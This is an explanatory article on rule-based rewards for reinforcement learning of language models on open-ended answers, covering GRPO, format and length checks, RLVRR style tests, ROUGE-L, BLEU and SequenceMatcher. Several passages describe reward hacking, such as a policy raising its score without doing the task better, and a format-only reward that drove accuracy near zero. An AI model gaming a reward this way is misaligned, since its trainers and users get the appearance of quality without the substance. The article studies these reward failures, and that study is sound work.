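# Rule-based rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended answers: format, longest-common-subsequence and keyword scores

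## Training on open-ended answers and the rewards available for it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the responses it writes and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, the model being trained is the policy, and each response it writes during training is a rollout. A rule-based reward is a score computed by a fixed program, with no trained model judging the response. These programs are standard in mathematics and coding, where they can test whether an answer is correct. Researchers have since tried them on open-ended tasks such as explanations, advice and long-form question answering, where many different responses can be good.

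### Answers that a program can check

Suppose one prompt asks for the sum of 17 and 25, and another asks why Facebook changed its company name. For the sum, the training data contain the number 42. A program compares the final number in the rollout with 42 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For the name change, the data can contain at most a reference answer, which is a good response written by a person or a stronger model. A policy will almost never produce the same three or four sentences as the reference answer, so exact matching returns 0 for a good explanation, as it does for nonsense.

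*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called RLVRR, includes several models' answers to the simpler question of whether Facebook changed its name. Two of the answers are right. One gives the new name, Meta Platforms, and the year, 2021, in a single sentence. The other adds the month and the company's plans for virtual reality. If either were the reference answer, exact matching would reject the other. Searching for the word "Meta" would accept both, but it would also accept a wrong answer from the same set, according to which the rebranding as Meta "did not materialize".

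Short answers cause some of the same trouble. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but do not match as strings, so checkers for mathematics rely on many hand-written equivalence rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) defines a rule-based verifier this way and notes that the rules struggle with pairs like "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accept are right, but that the programs recognise on average only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general-science questions they recognise 35% to 58%. This is likely because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes, valid answers outside mathematics are often free-form, and a typical verifier credits only one of several equivalent wordings.

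In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many Chinese exam questions have answers that rules can verify. Some of the questions came from school mathematics and others from college courses in at least 48 subjects. They found that 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions had single-term numerical answers that rules could verify. The reference answers in their school mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two datasets that researchers often use for this kind of training.

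These percentages probably overstate how widely the method applies, because examiners write questions so that markers can agree on the answer, and people who ask a chatbot for advice do not. The count may also miss a few suitable questions, since a program can check some answers that are not single numbers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based training, says that programs cannot verify correctness in the "vast majority of real-world tasks".

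### One training step

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with one prompt, to which the current policy writes a group of G rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Jiang and colleagues used 8 for open-ended prompts. The reward function then gives every rollout a number, and the algorithm turns each reward r_i into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, μ, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ:

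$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two mechanisms limit the change. The first uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network about the same size as the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computation of a second network.

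Suppose the policy writes three explanations of the name change that receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This standard deviation divides by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less gets 0.3, and advantages of −1, 0 and +1. The update pushes the policy away from the lowest-scoring explanation and towards the highest-scoring one. The middle explanation has no effect through its advantage, which is zero however good the explanation is.

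Only differences in reward within a group therefore affect the policy's training. Rewards of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 give the same three advantages as rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. A program that gives low scores to every response to a difficult prompt so does no harm by that alone. However, the formula also makes advantages larger relative to the reward differences when the spread is small, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among its biases. This matters a good deal for graded scores on open-ended text, because a gap of 0.01 may reflect only a synonym, and dividing by the standard deviation can give it as much effect as a larger gap. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits this division.

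If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient. Su and colleagues then set the normalised rewards to zero, reasoning that the prompt is too hard or too easy for the current policy, and a variant called DAPO discards such groups. Exact matching on the Facebook prompt would give equal rewards in practically every group. Open-ended tasks therefore need a reward that distinguishes the qualities of responses to the same prompt, as *MatrixReward* (2026) states. The formula does not require rewards to be 0 or 1, and *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as well suited to such tasks because it can learn from any scale of quality.

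Using one reward per response also limits how precise the training signal can be, because every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. If an explanation of the name change has a clear argument but one false date, the update reinforces or discourages both together.

### Where the reward can come from

GRPO can use a reward from any source, and the possible sources differ mostly in what input they need. None of them measures quality directly, so a policy can raise its reward without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. GRPO reinforces this behavior just as it reinforces a real improvement.

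A rule-based score comes from a program that takes the rollout and material prepared for that prompt, usually a reference answer or something drawn from one, such as a list of required keywords or an expected length. The program may check the format, measure how much wording the rollout shares with the reference answer, or count the keywords. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, gives the usual case for such programs: they return the same score every time, almost instantly and nearly free, and a person can work out what they push the model towards. The scoring during training uses no trained model, but the preparation may. Jiang and colleagues had a language model extract the keywords and write small Python checks for each prompt before training, then used only the program to score rollouts.

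The same reference answers permit training with no reward at all. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce each reference answer word by word. For a prompt x and a reference answer z, it minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the reference answer when it has seen all the tokens before it. The model never writes anything of its own during SFT, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning with a reference answer lets the policy find its own wording and brings in the reference only to score the result. SFT is simpler and uses the same data, which makes it the natural baseline for any reward built on reference answers.

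An **outcome reward model** is a trained model that reads a whole response and gives it one score. It is usually trained on comparisons, each containing a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred, and one that the annotator rejected. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model trained this way needs only a prompt and a response, so it can score responses to prompts that have no reference answer. However, the comparisons must be collected first, and a reward model that Li and colleagues used as a baseline needed about 80,000. They also trained a much smaller reward model, PrefBERT, on 19,000 examples with quality ratings from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads a reference answer along with the response, so rule-based rewards are not the only ones that can require a reference. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) identify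 reward hacking as the main weakness of learned reward models.

A **process reward model** scores each step of a response. As *DeepSeekMath* describes, GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. A mistake in the fourth line of a proof therefore lowers the advantage of the tokens up to and including that line, but does not affect later tokens. This method requires a response that divides into steps and a model that can tell a good step from a bad one. Su and colleagues call assessing single steps reliably an open challenge even in reasoning tasks. The steps in a piece of advice are harder to identify, and a paragraph may be unnecessary or badly placed without being wrong.

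**LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade the response, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Its input is the prompt, the response, the rubric and, where one exists, a reference answer. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives each criterion a positive or negative weight, adds the weights of the criteria that the response meets, and divides by the total positive weight. A rubric for the Facebook prompt might give 3 points for the new name, 5 for the company's stated reason, and −2 for an invented lawsuit. A response with all three would earn (3 + 5 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. If correctness is the only criterion, the reward is the ordinary 1 or 0.

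A judge can recognise a correct idea in unfamiliar words, which string comparison cannot do. It is more dependable when it has a reference answer. When Su and colleagues had two language models judge whether responses matched expert-written answers, the two sets of judgements agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86). *MatrixReward* warns that without a reference answer, the same numerical score may stand for different standards on different prompts. This problem does not affect GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. The more practical objection is the amount of grading required. A run with 10,000 prompts and 8 rollouts for each, the size that Jiang and colleagues used, needs 80,000 gradings for a single pass through the data.

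**The policy's own probability of the reference answer.** The policy writes some reasoning. The training program appends the reference answer and computes the probability the policy assigns to it, given the prompt and the reasoning. A higher probability gives a higher reward. This method needs a reference answer but no second model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced a version called VeriFree, which uses the plain probability of the whole reference answer.

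*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) explains why VeriFree suits only short answers. VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy produces the reference answer, which on average equals the reward from sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match. It therefore needs no checker but has the same trouble with long text as exact matching. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a high probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is about 4 in 10²⁰, which is too small a reward to learn from. The logarithm of that probability is about −45, and it still varies enough to be useful for training. The paper found that the log-probability was the only one of these rewards that worked on both short and long answers, though on long ones it did no better than SFT. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the mean of the token probabilities,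 0.8 in this example, because a product reacts too strongly to small changes such as synonyms.

These rewards grade the reasoning before an answer, but not the policy's own answer. A rule-based score is instead computed from the text that a user would see.

### OpenAI's "Rule Based Rewards"

The name "rule-based rewards" also belongs to a different method. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI trained models to refuse or answer sensitive requests in the right manner. Their rules are sentences in plain English, such as that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not judge the user. The researchers broke the rules into yes-or-no statements about a response, and a language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. A weighted sum of features built from these probabilities was then added to the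 score of an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here φ_i is one such feature and w_i is its weight, which the researchers fitted on synthetic examples of better and worse responses. The method combines an LLM judge that follows a rubric with an outcome reward model. How well it works depends on the grader. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest grading model was right about 44% of the time and the largest about 94%. A program that counts words or looks for a keyword avoids these grading errors, but no short program can tell whether a refusal is judgmental.

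## Format and style checks

The simplest rule-based reward checks only the layout of a response. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation with one section headed "Short answer" and another headed "Reasons". The program searches the rollout with a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

```python
import re

def has_sections(answer: str) -> int:
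    pattern = r"## Short answer\n+[^#\s].*## Reasons\n+[^#\s]"
    return int(re.search(pattern, answer, re.DOTALL) is not None)
```

The pattern requires both headings, in this order, with some text under each. A single letter under each heading is enough to pass, and a stray space after a heading makes a good response fail.

Training on mathematics often uses the same kind of check on tags. For its R1 model, DeepSeek rewarded responses that put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check. It looks for the final answer in a LaTeX box and uses SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, to test whether the contents are a valid expression. An empty box fails, as does "x +* 2", but a wrong answer passes if it is well-formed.

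If 3 of 8 rollouts in a GRPO group pass a binary check, their advantages are about +1.29 and those of the other five are about −0.77. Once all eight pass, the check provides no training signal.

### Graded checks on length and layout

A graded check can score differences in length or structure between responses that both have the right headings. A program can count the paragraphs, headings or list items in the rollout (a) and in the reference answer (b) and return 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b). If the reference has four paragraphs, a rollout with three scores 0.75 and one with eight scores 0.5. The formula is undefined when both counts are zero, so that case needs a separate rule. The score does not measure whether the paragraph breaks come in sensible places.

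Length needs more care, because a policy can increase it indefinitely. Xin and colleagues divide the length of the response by the maximum length to get x, and choose a turning point p, by default 0.5. Up to the turning point, their length reward is

$$1 - \frac{(p - x)^2}{p^2}$$

and beyond it

$$1 - \frac{2(x - p)^2}{(1 - p)^2}$$

With the default p, a response scores 0.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 1 at half, 0.5 at three quarters and −1 at the maximum. The score falls steeply for longer responses to prevent truncation, where a response reaches the limit before its conclusion. When Xin and colleagues instead combined a reward for correct answers with one that rose in proportion to length, 52.9% of responses reached the limit by step 54, and accuracy fell sharply. With p set to 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

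This curve suits mathematics, where there is no reference length and longer reasoning can help. For advice or explanation, a program can compare the response's word count with the reference answer's, which at least varies with the question.

### The style reward in RLVRR

Writing suitable checks by hand for thousands of prompts would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them. The model reads a reference answer and picks three to six measurable features of its presentation, such as length, number of paragraphs, or use of bold text and lists. The researchers instructed the model to ignore factual content and allow small variations. For each feature, the model writes a short Python function that takes a response and returns true or false. It also gives each function a weight, and the weights must sum to 1.

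This all happens before training. Generating the tests for 10,000 prompts cost an estimated $4.26. During training, the program runs the stored functions on each rollout and adds up the weights of those that return true:

$$\text{style reward} = w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \dots + w_N t_N$$

Here N is the number of tests, w_n is the weight of the nth test, and t_n is 1 if that test returns true and 0 otherwise. No language model runs when the style reward scores a rollout, although the abstract of the RLVRR paper describes this reward as using "LLM-based verification".

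Suppose the reference answer on Facebook's change of name has 120 words in two paragraphs, with a list of three reasons and the new name in bold. The language model might write this test for length:

```python
def evaluate(answer: str) -> bool:
    return 90 <= len(answer.split()) <= 150
```

The full set, with invented weights, might score a rollout of 135 words in four paragraphs as follows:

| Test | Weight | Rollout | Score |
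|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 150 words | 0.4 | 135 words | 0.4 |
| Two or three paragraphs | 0.2 | Four paragraphs | 0 |
| A list of at least three items | 0.3 | Three items | 0.3 |
| Some text in bold | 0.1 | None | 0 |
| **Style reward** | | | **0.7** |

The same rollout would score 0.5 with equal weights. With the unequal weights, a rollout with the same layout but three invented reasons would also score 0.7, so Jiang and colleagues average the style reward with a content reward based on keywords.

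The prompt for writing the tests contains the reference answer but not the question, so the language model cannot determine whether the question required the three-item list or the model that wrote the reference just tends to use lists. The budget also lists one set of style tests per prompt, although the content reward uses three references, so a good response in a different layout loses points. Jiang and colleagues ran each reference through its own checks and removed prompts where both its content and style scores were below 0.7. Taken literally, that rule keeps a prompt whose reference fails its style tests, as long as the content score is at least 0.7. Deleting any test that the reference fails would be safer.

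To see how much each part contributed, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model with 3 billion parameters and no instruction training, with parts of the reward removed. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended answers and instruction following:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 9.6 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 |
| Style only | 18.1 |
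| Content only | 28.3 |
| Content and style, without the style weights | 29.9 |
| Content and style, with the style weights | 31.1 |

Adding style to content raises the score by 2.8 points, of which the weights account for 1.2. Each score is the mean of three runs, but the paper does not give the spread between runs, so the 1.2-point effect of the weights is less certain than the 2.8-point total.

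The benefit of style was also uneven. Removing it lowered scores by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4.1-mini compares two whole answers. Scores fell by only 1.1 points each on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response follows explicit instructions. One possible reason is that the judge rates answers higher when their layout resembles that of the reference answers, which came from a model of the same family. If so, part of the 2.8 points reflects this bias, and human readers might value the change less.

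The style score stopped rising after about 60 training steps, while the content score kept improving slowly. This is to be expected, since the style score tests length and layout, which a policy can get right without learning more about the subject.

### Training with no correct answers

Rewarding style alone raised the open-ended average from 9.6 to 18.1, about 40% of the gain from the full reward. In mathematics, rewarding format alone can appear to help far more. Xin and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on about 17,000 problems and compared three rewards. The first rewarded correct answers, the second rewarded only a valid expression in the box, and the third combined the box check with the length curve. The last two never used the correct answers. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of competition and textbook problems.

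| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

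For about the first 15 steps, the format reward improved the 7B Qwen model as much as rewarding correct answers did. By then the model had made about 85% of its total improvement, and the format-only run barely improved afterward. Its final gain was 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 from rewarding correct answers. On Mathstral, the format reward alone produced less than half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

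The models got better at mathematics without being told which answers were right. Xin and colleagues argue that they could already solve the problems and that training made them do so more reliably. The untrained 7B model found the right answer at least once in 64 tries for 94.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, and this figure was the same after format-only training. The untrained model often spoiled its responses with repetition, including long runs of boxes, but this mostly disappeared within 15 training steps.

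A comparison with supervised fine-tuning supports this explanation. With random sampling on MATH500, the untrained model gave a valid format 87.3% of the time and a correct answer 61.7% of the time. Format-only GRPO raised these figures to 96.3% and 70.1%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correctly formatted responses did about as well, at 95.0% and 71.3%. Fine-tuning on worked reference solutions reduced accuracy to 51.3%. The improvement seems to have come from selecting the model's own well-formed solutions, whether through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

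The case for the length reward is weaker. With it, the 7B model scored 3.8 points higher than with training on correct answers, but more than half of that lead comes from two extra problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. Xin and colleagues also tried a length curve made of two straight lines, with the same peak and end points. It averaged 51.0, slightly below format alone and well below the smooth curve's 56.8. They present this result as evidence that the exact shape is unimportant, but either the shape matters a good deal or differences of this size are partly noise.

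The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. On three sets that Xin and colleagues believe the models had not seen, rewarding format alone raised the 7B model's score from 5.2 to 14.6, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 16.3, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### When a format reward destroys accuracy

A much smaller experiment from 2026 had the opposite result. It used 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a reward that depended only on format. The model was instructed to show step-by-step working, with the final answer in tags.

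| Training step | Accuracy | Format compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.968 |
| 40 | 0.037 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

By the end, every response had the right format but almost none had the right answer. The accuracy measure took the last number in each response as the answer. This measure agreed well with an LLM judge on a separate sample of 500 responses, so measurement error probably does not explain the drop in accuracy.

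Neither reward checked the reasoning, even though one was stricter than the other. Tags can contain anything, while Xin and colleagues required valid mathematics, but their program would also have given full marks to a boxed "1" with no working.

The models' starting points differ more. The 7B model already formatted most responses correctly and had strong mathematical ability, so training had little to change before nearly all rollouts passed and the advantages vanished. The 0.5B model failed the format check more than half the time, so GRPO had a strong signal to reinforce whatever distinguished the passing responses, whether or not it helped with the problem. Brevity is a likely candidate, because the small model had a limit of 512 tokens, against 3,072 for the larger ones, and a response that skips the working is more likely to reach its closing tag within the limit. This is a guess,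 because the results do not include the collapsed model's responses.

Most of the drop in accuracy happened by step 20, when accuracy had fallen to 0.060 and the format score was still rising. Rewards later stopped differing, which can explain why accuracy did not recover, but not why it fell. Stopping the run when the format score leveled off would therefore have been too late to prevent most of the drop.

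The small experiment used one random seed and differs from the larger study in model, data, check and length limit, so the cause remains uncertain. Xin and colleagues warn, though, that their method works only if the base model is already strong at the task. Both results fit that condition, since a format reward can bring out an ability but does nothing to preserve it.

Rewarding format brings out less of a model's existing ability on open-ended answers than on mathematics problems. On a mathematics benchmark, a correct solution gets no credit without a readable final answer, so learning the format turns some failures into successes. But adding a heading to an incorrect explanation of why Facebook changed its name does not make it correct.

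### Making the format score depend on content

Dropping format from the reward can reduce format compliance. In another run of the small experiment, which rewarded only the answer, compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. When the reward was the sum of the format and answer scores, compliance rose to 0.838 and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325.

Simple addition still pays for a well-formatted wrong answer. *KBQA-R1* (2026) describes a system that removes this payment. It trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions by querying Freebase, a large database of facts, over several turns. The answer score, r_outcome, measures the overlap between the model's set of answers and the correct set, and is zero when they share nothing. The format score, r_format, covers whether the tags are complete and in order. The total reward is

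$$R = \lambda_{\text{outcome}} \, r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_{\text{format}} \, \mathbb{I}[r_{\text{outcome}} > 0] \, r_{\text{format}}$$

where the λ terms are weights and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the answer score is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The difference is clearest on a prompt that the policy cannot yet solve. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong, two are well formatted, and good format is worth 0.1. Simple addition gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Standard GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a bonus meant to be minor determines the whole update. Under the conditional rule, all four rewards are zero and the policy isn't updated. *KBQA-R1* has some further protection because its version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would stay at ±0.05 even with simple addition.

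The disadvantage is that the policy learns nothing about format from prompts it gets wrong, which could be most of them early in training. The Llama model avoided much of this problem because it had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on successful examples with correct tags. Removing the format reward lowered its scores on three question sets by about 2 points each (from 83.4 to 81.1 on WebQSP, for instance). This supports using a format reward, but the ablation did not compare the conditional version with simple addition.

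Xin and colleagues gave a response a positive length reward only if its format was right. This stops a malformed response from gaining reward by being the ideal length, but the condition does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

On open-ended tasks, the condition in *KBQA-R1* would need a higher threshold. A content score based on shared words or keywords is rarely exactly zero, so almost any response on the right topic would qualify for the format bonus. Suppose one rollout scores 0.1 for content and 0.9 for style, and another scores 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the two scores gives both rollouts 0.5, even if style counts only when content is above zero. If style counts only when content reaches 0.3, the first rollout drops to 0.05 and the second stays at 0.5. However, two rollouts with content scores of 0.29 and 0.31 may be equally good and still receive very different rewards. Multiplying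 the style score by the content score avoids this jump and still gives little reward to a well-formatted answer with poor content.

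## Longest common subsequence and other overlap with a reference answer

A format score needs to be paired with a content score, and the kind that takes the least compute compares the rollout's wording with the reference answer's. A plain count of shared words ignores order, so it gives "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" the same score. Most overlap scores therefore give credit for words that appear in the same order in both texts. They differ mainly in whether the matching words must also be next to each other.

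### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of its words and keeping the rest in order. For example, "police the gunman" is a subsequence of "police killed the gunman", but "gunman police" is not. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest subsequence they share. Two texts can have more than one LCS, but the scores use only the length.

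Checking every subsequence would take far too long, since a text of m words has 2^m of them. The standard method, dynamic programming, solves the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and builds up from there. Let C(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i words of the reference answer, x, and the first j words of the rollout, y. Then

$$C(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \text{ or } j = 0 \\ C(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } x_i = y_j \\ \max\big(C(i-1,\,j),\; C(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

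If the two texts end in the same word, pairing those last words adds one to the best result for everything before them. If the last words differ, they cannot be paired, so the program tries dropping each one in turn and keeps the better result.

The table below compares "police killed the gunman" (down the side) with "the gunman police killed" (along the top). The sentences come from *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), a paper on scoring machine-written summaries.

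| | – | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the row for "killed", the last cell is 2 because the words match and the cell diagonally above it is 1. In the next row, for "the", the words in the last cell differ, so the program copies the larger of the values above and to the left, which is also 2. The bottom right cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence, 2. Both "police killed" and "the gunman" have that length, but they appear in opposite orders in the two sentences, so a common subsequence can't include both.

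The program fills one cell for each pair of words, so the work grows with m × n. Two texts of 300 words need 90,000 cells. A pass over 10,000 prompts with 8 rollouts each needs about 7.2 billion, which takes seconds or minutes of processor time in a compiled language. Each row depends only on the row above it, so the program never has to store the whole table:

```python
def lcs_length(ref, out):
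    row = [0] * (len(out) + 1)
    for r in ref:
        diagonal = 0
        for j, o in enumerate(out, 1):
            above = row[j]
            row[j] = diagonal + 1 if r == o else max(above, row[j - 1])
            diagonal = above
    return row[-1]
```

### ROUGE-L

An LCS of 5 words is long for an 8-word sentence and short for a page of text, so the length has to become a share of something. Lin divides it by the length of each text. With m words in the reference and n in the text under evaluation, recall and precision are

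$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m} \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}$$

Recall is the share of the reference that the rollout reproduces in order, and precision is the share of the rollout that matches. ROUGE-L combines them in an F-score, where β sets the weight of recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

With β = 1, substituting the two fractions gives a simpler form:

$$F_1 = \frac{2RP}{R+P} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

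For the summarisation contests of the time, Lin made β so large that only recall counted. This is reasonable when the contest fixes the length of a summary, but it would be a mistake in a training reward, because adding a word to a rollout can never lower its recall. The rest of this section uses β = 1. A rollout that contained an entire 8-word reference followed by 24 unrelated words would then have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F-score of 0.4. A rollout consisting of only the reference's first two words would have the same F-score, with a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 1.

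Suppose the reference answer is "the drug lowers blood pressure by widening vessels". One rollout, "the drug widens vessels and lowers blood pressure", is an accurate paraphrase. Both sentences have 8 words, and their LCS, "the drug lowers blood pressure", has 5, so precision, recall and the F-score are all 0.625. Another rollout, "the drug raises blood pressure by widening vessels", is false, but it scores 0.875 because 7 of its 8 words match the reference in order.

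If these were the only two rollouts in a GRPO group, the false sentence would get an advantage of +1 and the true one would get −1, so the update would make the false claim more probable.

ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's wording survives in order. The false rollout loses only one match for using "raises", the same as for any other substitution, although the word reverses the meaning. The true sentence "the drug reduces blood pressure by widening vessels" also scores 0.875, so no threshold could separate it from the false one. The error lowers the score even less in a long answer, where a rollout that reproduced a 200-word reference with one verb reversed would score 0.995.

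The paraphrase loses more because it puts the mechanism before the effect. It shares six words with the reference, but "vessels" comes too early to be in the LCS. Reducing words to their stems, so that "widens" matches "widening", would not help, because the LCS could still include words from only the mechanism or the effect.

A second reference answer can correct this ranking. With several references, Lin scores the text against each and keeps the highest score. If the paraphrase were another reference, the true rollout would score 1, while the false one would stay at 0.875. This works only if one of the references resembles the policy's wording, which is less likely for a long answer because it can be ordered and worded in far more ways than one sentence.

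Reordering whole sentences can also lower the score. Suppose the reference is "The drug widens vessels. Blood pressure falls." and a rollout reverses the two sentences. If each text is treated as one sequence of seven words, the LCS is 4 and the score is 0.571. Lin's summary-level version compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the rollout and counts the reference words that belong to any of the resulting LCSs. Here it counts all seven and returns 1. This version can also score a rollout too high, because it may match one reference sentence to words scattered over several sentences of the rollout. Software packages often include both versions, so two papers that report "ROUGE-L" may not have computed the same score.

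Another weakness is that LCS ignores gaps between matches. If the reference is A B C D E F G, then A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have an LCS of 4, although only the first keeps A B C D together. Lin defined a weighted version, ROUGE-W, that gives more credit to consecutive matches. It scores the two sequences 0.571 and 0.286.

Long texts also contain accidental matches. "The company raised money by selling shares" is unrelated to blood pressure, but it shares "the" and "by" with the reference and scores 0.267. In sequences of random symbols, the expected LCS grows in proportion to their length, so this background score does not fall to zero as the texts get longer. GRPO subtracts the part of it that all the rollouts share, but noise remains because one rollout may have a few more accidental matches than another. Running the LCS on a list of keywords instead of every word removes many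 of these matches.

### BLEU

BLEU counts runs of adjacent words, called n-grams. "Blood pressure" is a 2-gram and "lowers blood pressure" is a 3-gram. Researchers designed the score for machine translation, and Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, use it as a reward for training language models to follow instructions. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes p_n, the share of the rollout's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines them:

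$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The weights w_n are normally 1/4 each, which makes the exponential the fourth root of p₁p₂p₃p₄. BLEU counts an n-gram no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" does not raise the score indefinitely. With several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them. An answer can therefore get BLEU credit for phrases from different references, while its ROUGE-L score comes from a single reference.

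BP is the brevity penalty, where c is the length of the rollout and r is the length of the closest reference. Without it, a policy could score well by writing only a few words that were likely to match. Every n-gram in "The drug lowers blood" appears in the reference, but the rollout is half as long, so its score is e^(1−2), or 0.368. BLEU has no separate penalty for excess length, but unmatched words lower every p_n.

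For the false sentence about the drug, the four precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 0.125 and the score is 0.595. The true paraphrase has precisions of 6/8, 3/7, 1/6 and 0/5. It shares no run of four words with the reference, so its product and score are both zero.

That zero is a problem for training because if no rollout in a group shares a 4-gram with the reference, they all score 0 and GRPO gets no signal from the prompt, even when some are much closer to the reference than others. Chang and colleagues prevent this with smoothing, which restores a difference between bad and worse matches. One common form adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction. This gives 0.369 for the paraphrase and 0.661 for the false sentence, so the false sentence still wrongly scores higher.

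### Python's SequenceMatcher

Programmers often use a ready-made function from Python's *difflib*, a module for comparing sequences. Its SequenceMatcher class first finds the longest unbroken block that the two sequences share. It then repeats the search in the parts to the left of the block, and in the parts to the right, until no matches remain. If the blocks contain M items altogether and the two sequences contain T, the similarity is

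$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

This is the same formula as ROUGE-L with β = 1, except that M replaces the LCS. For the true paraphrase, the longest block is "lowers blood pressure". Both texts have "the drug" to the left of this block, and the rollout has nothing to the right of it, so M is 5 and the ratio is 0.625, as before.

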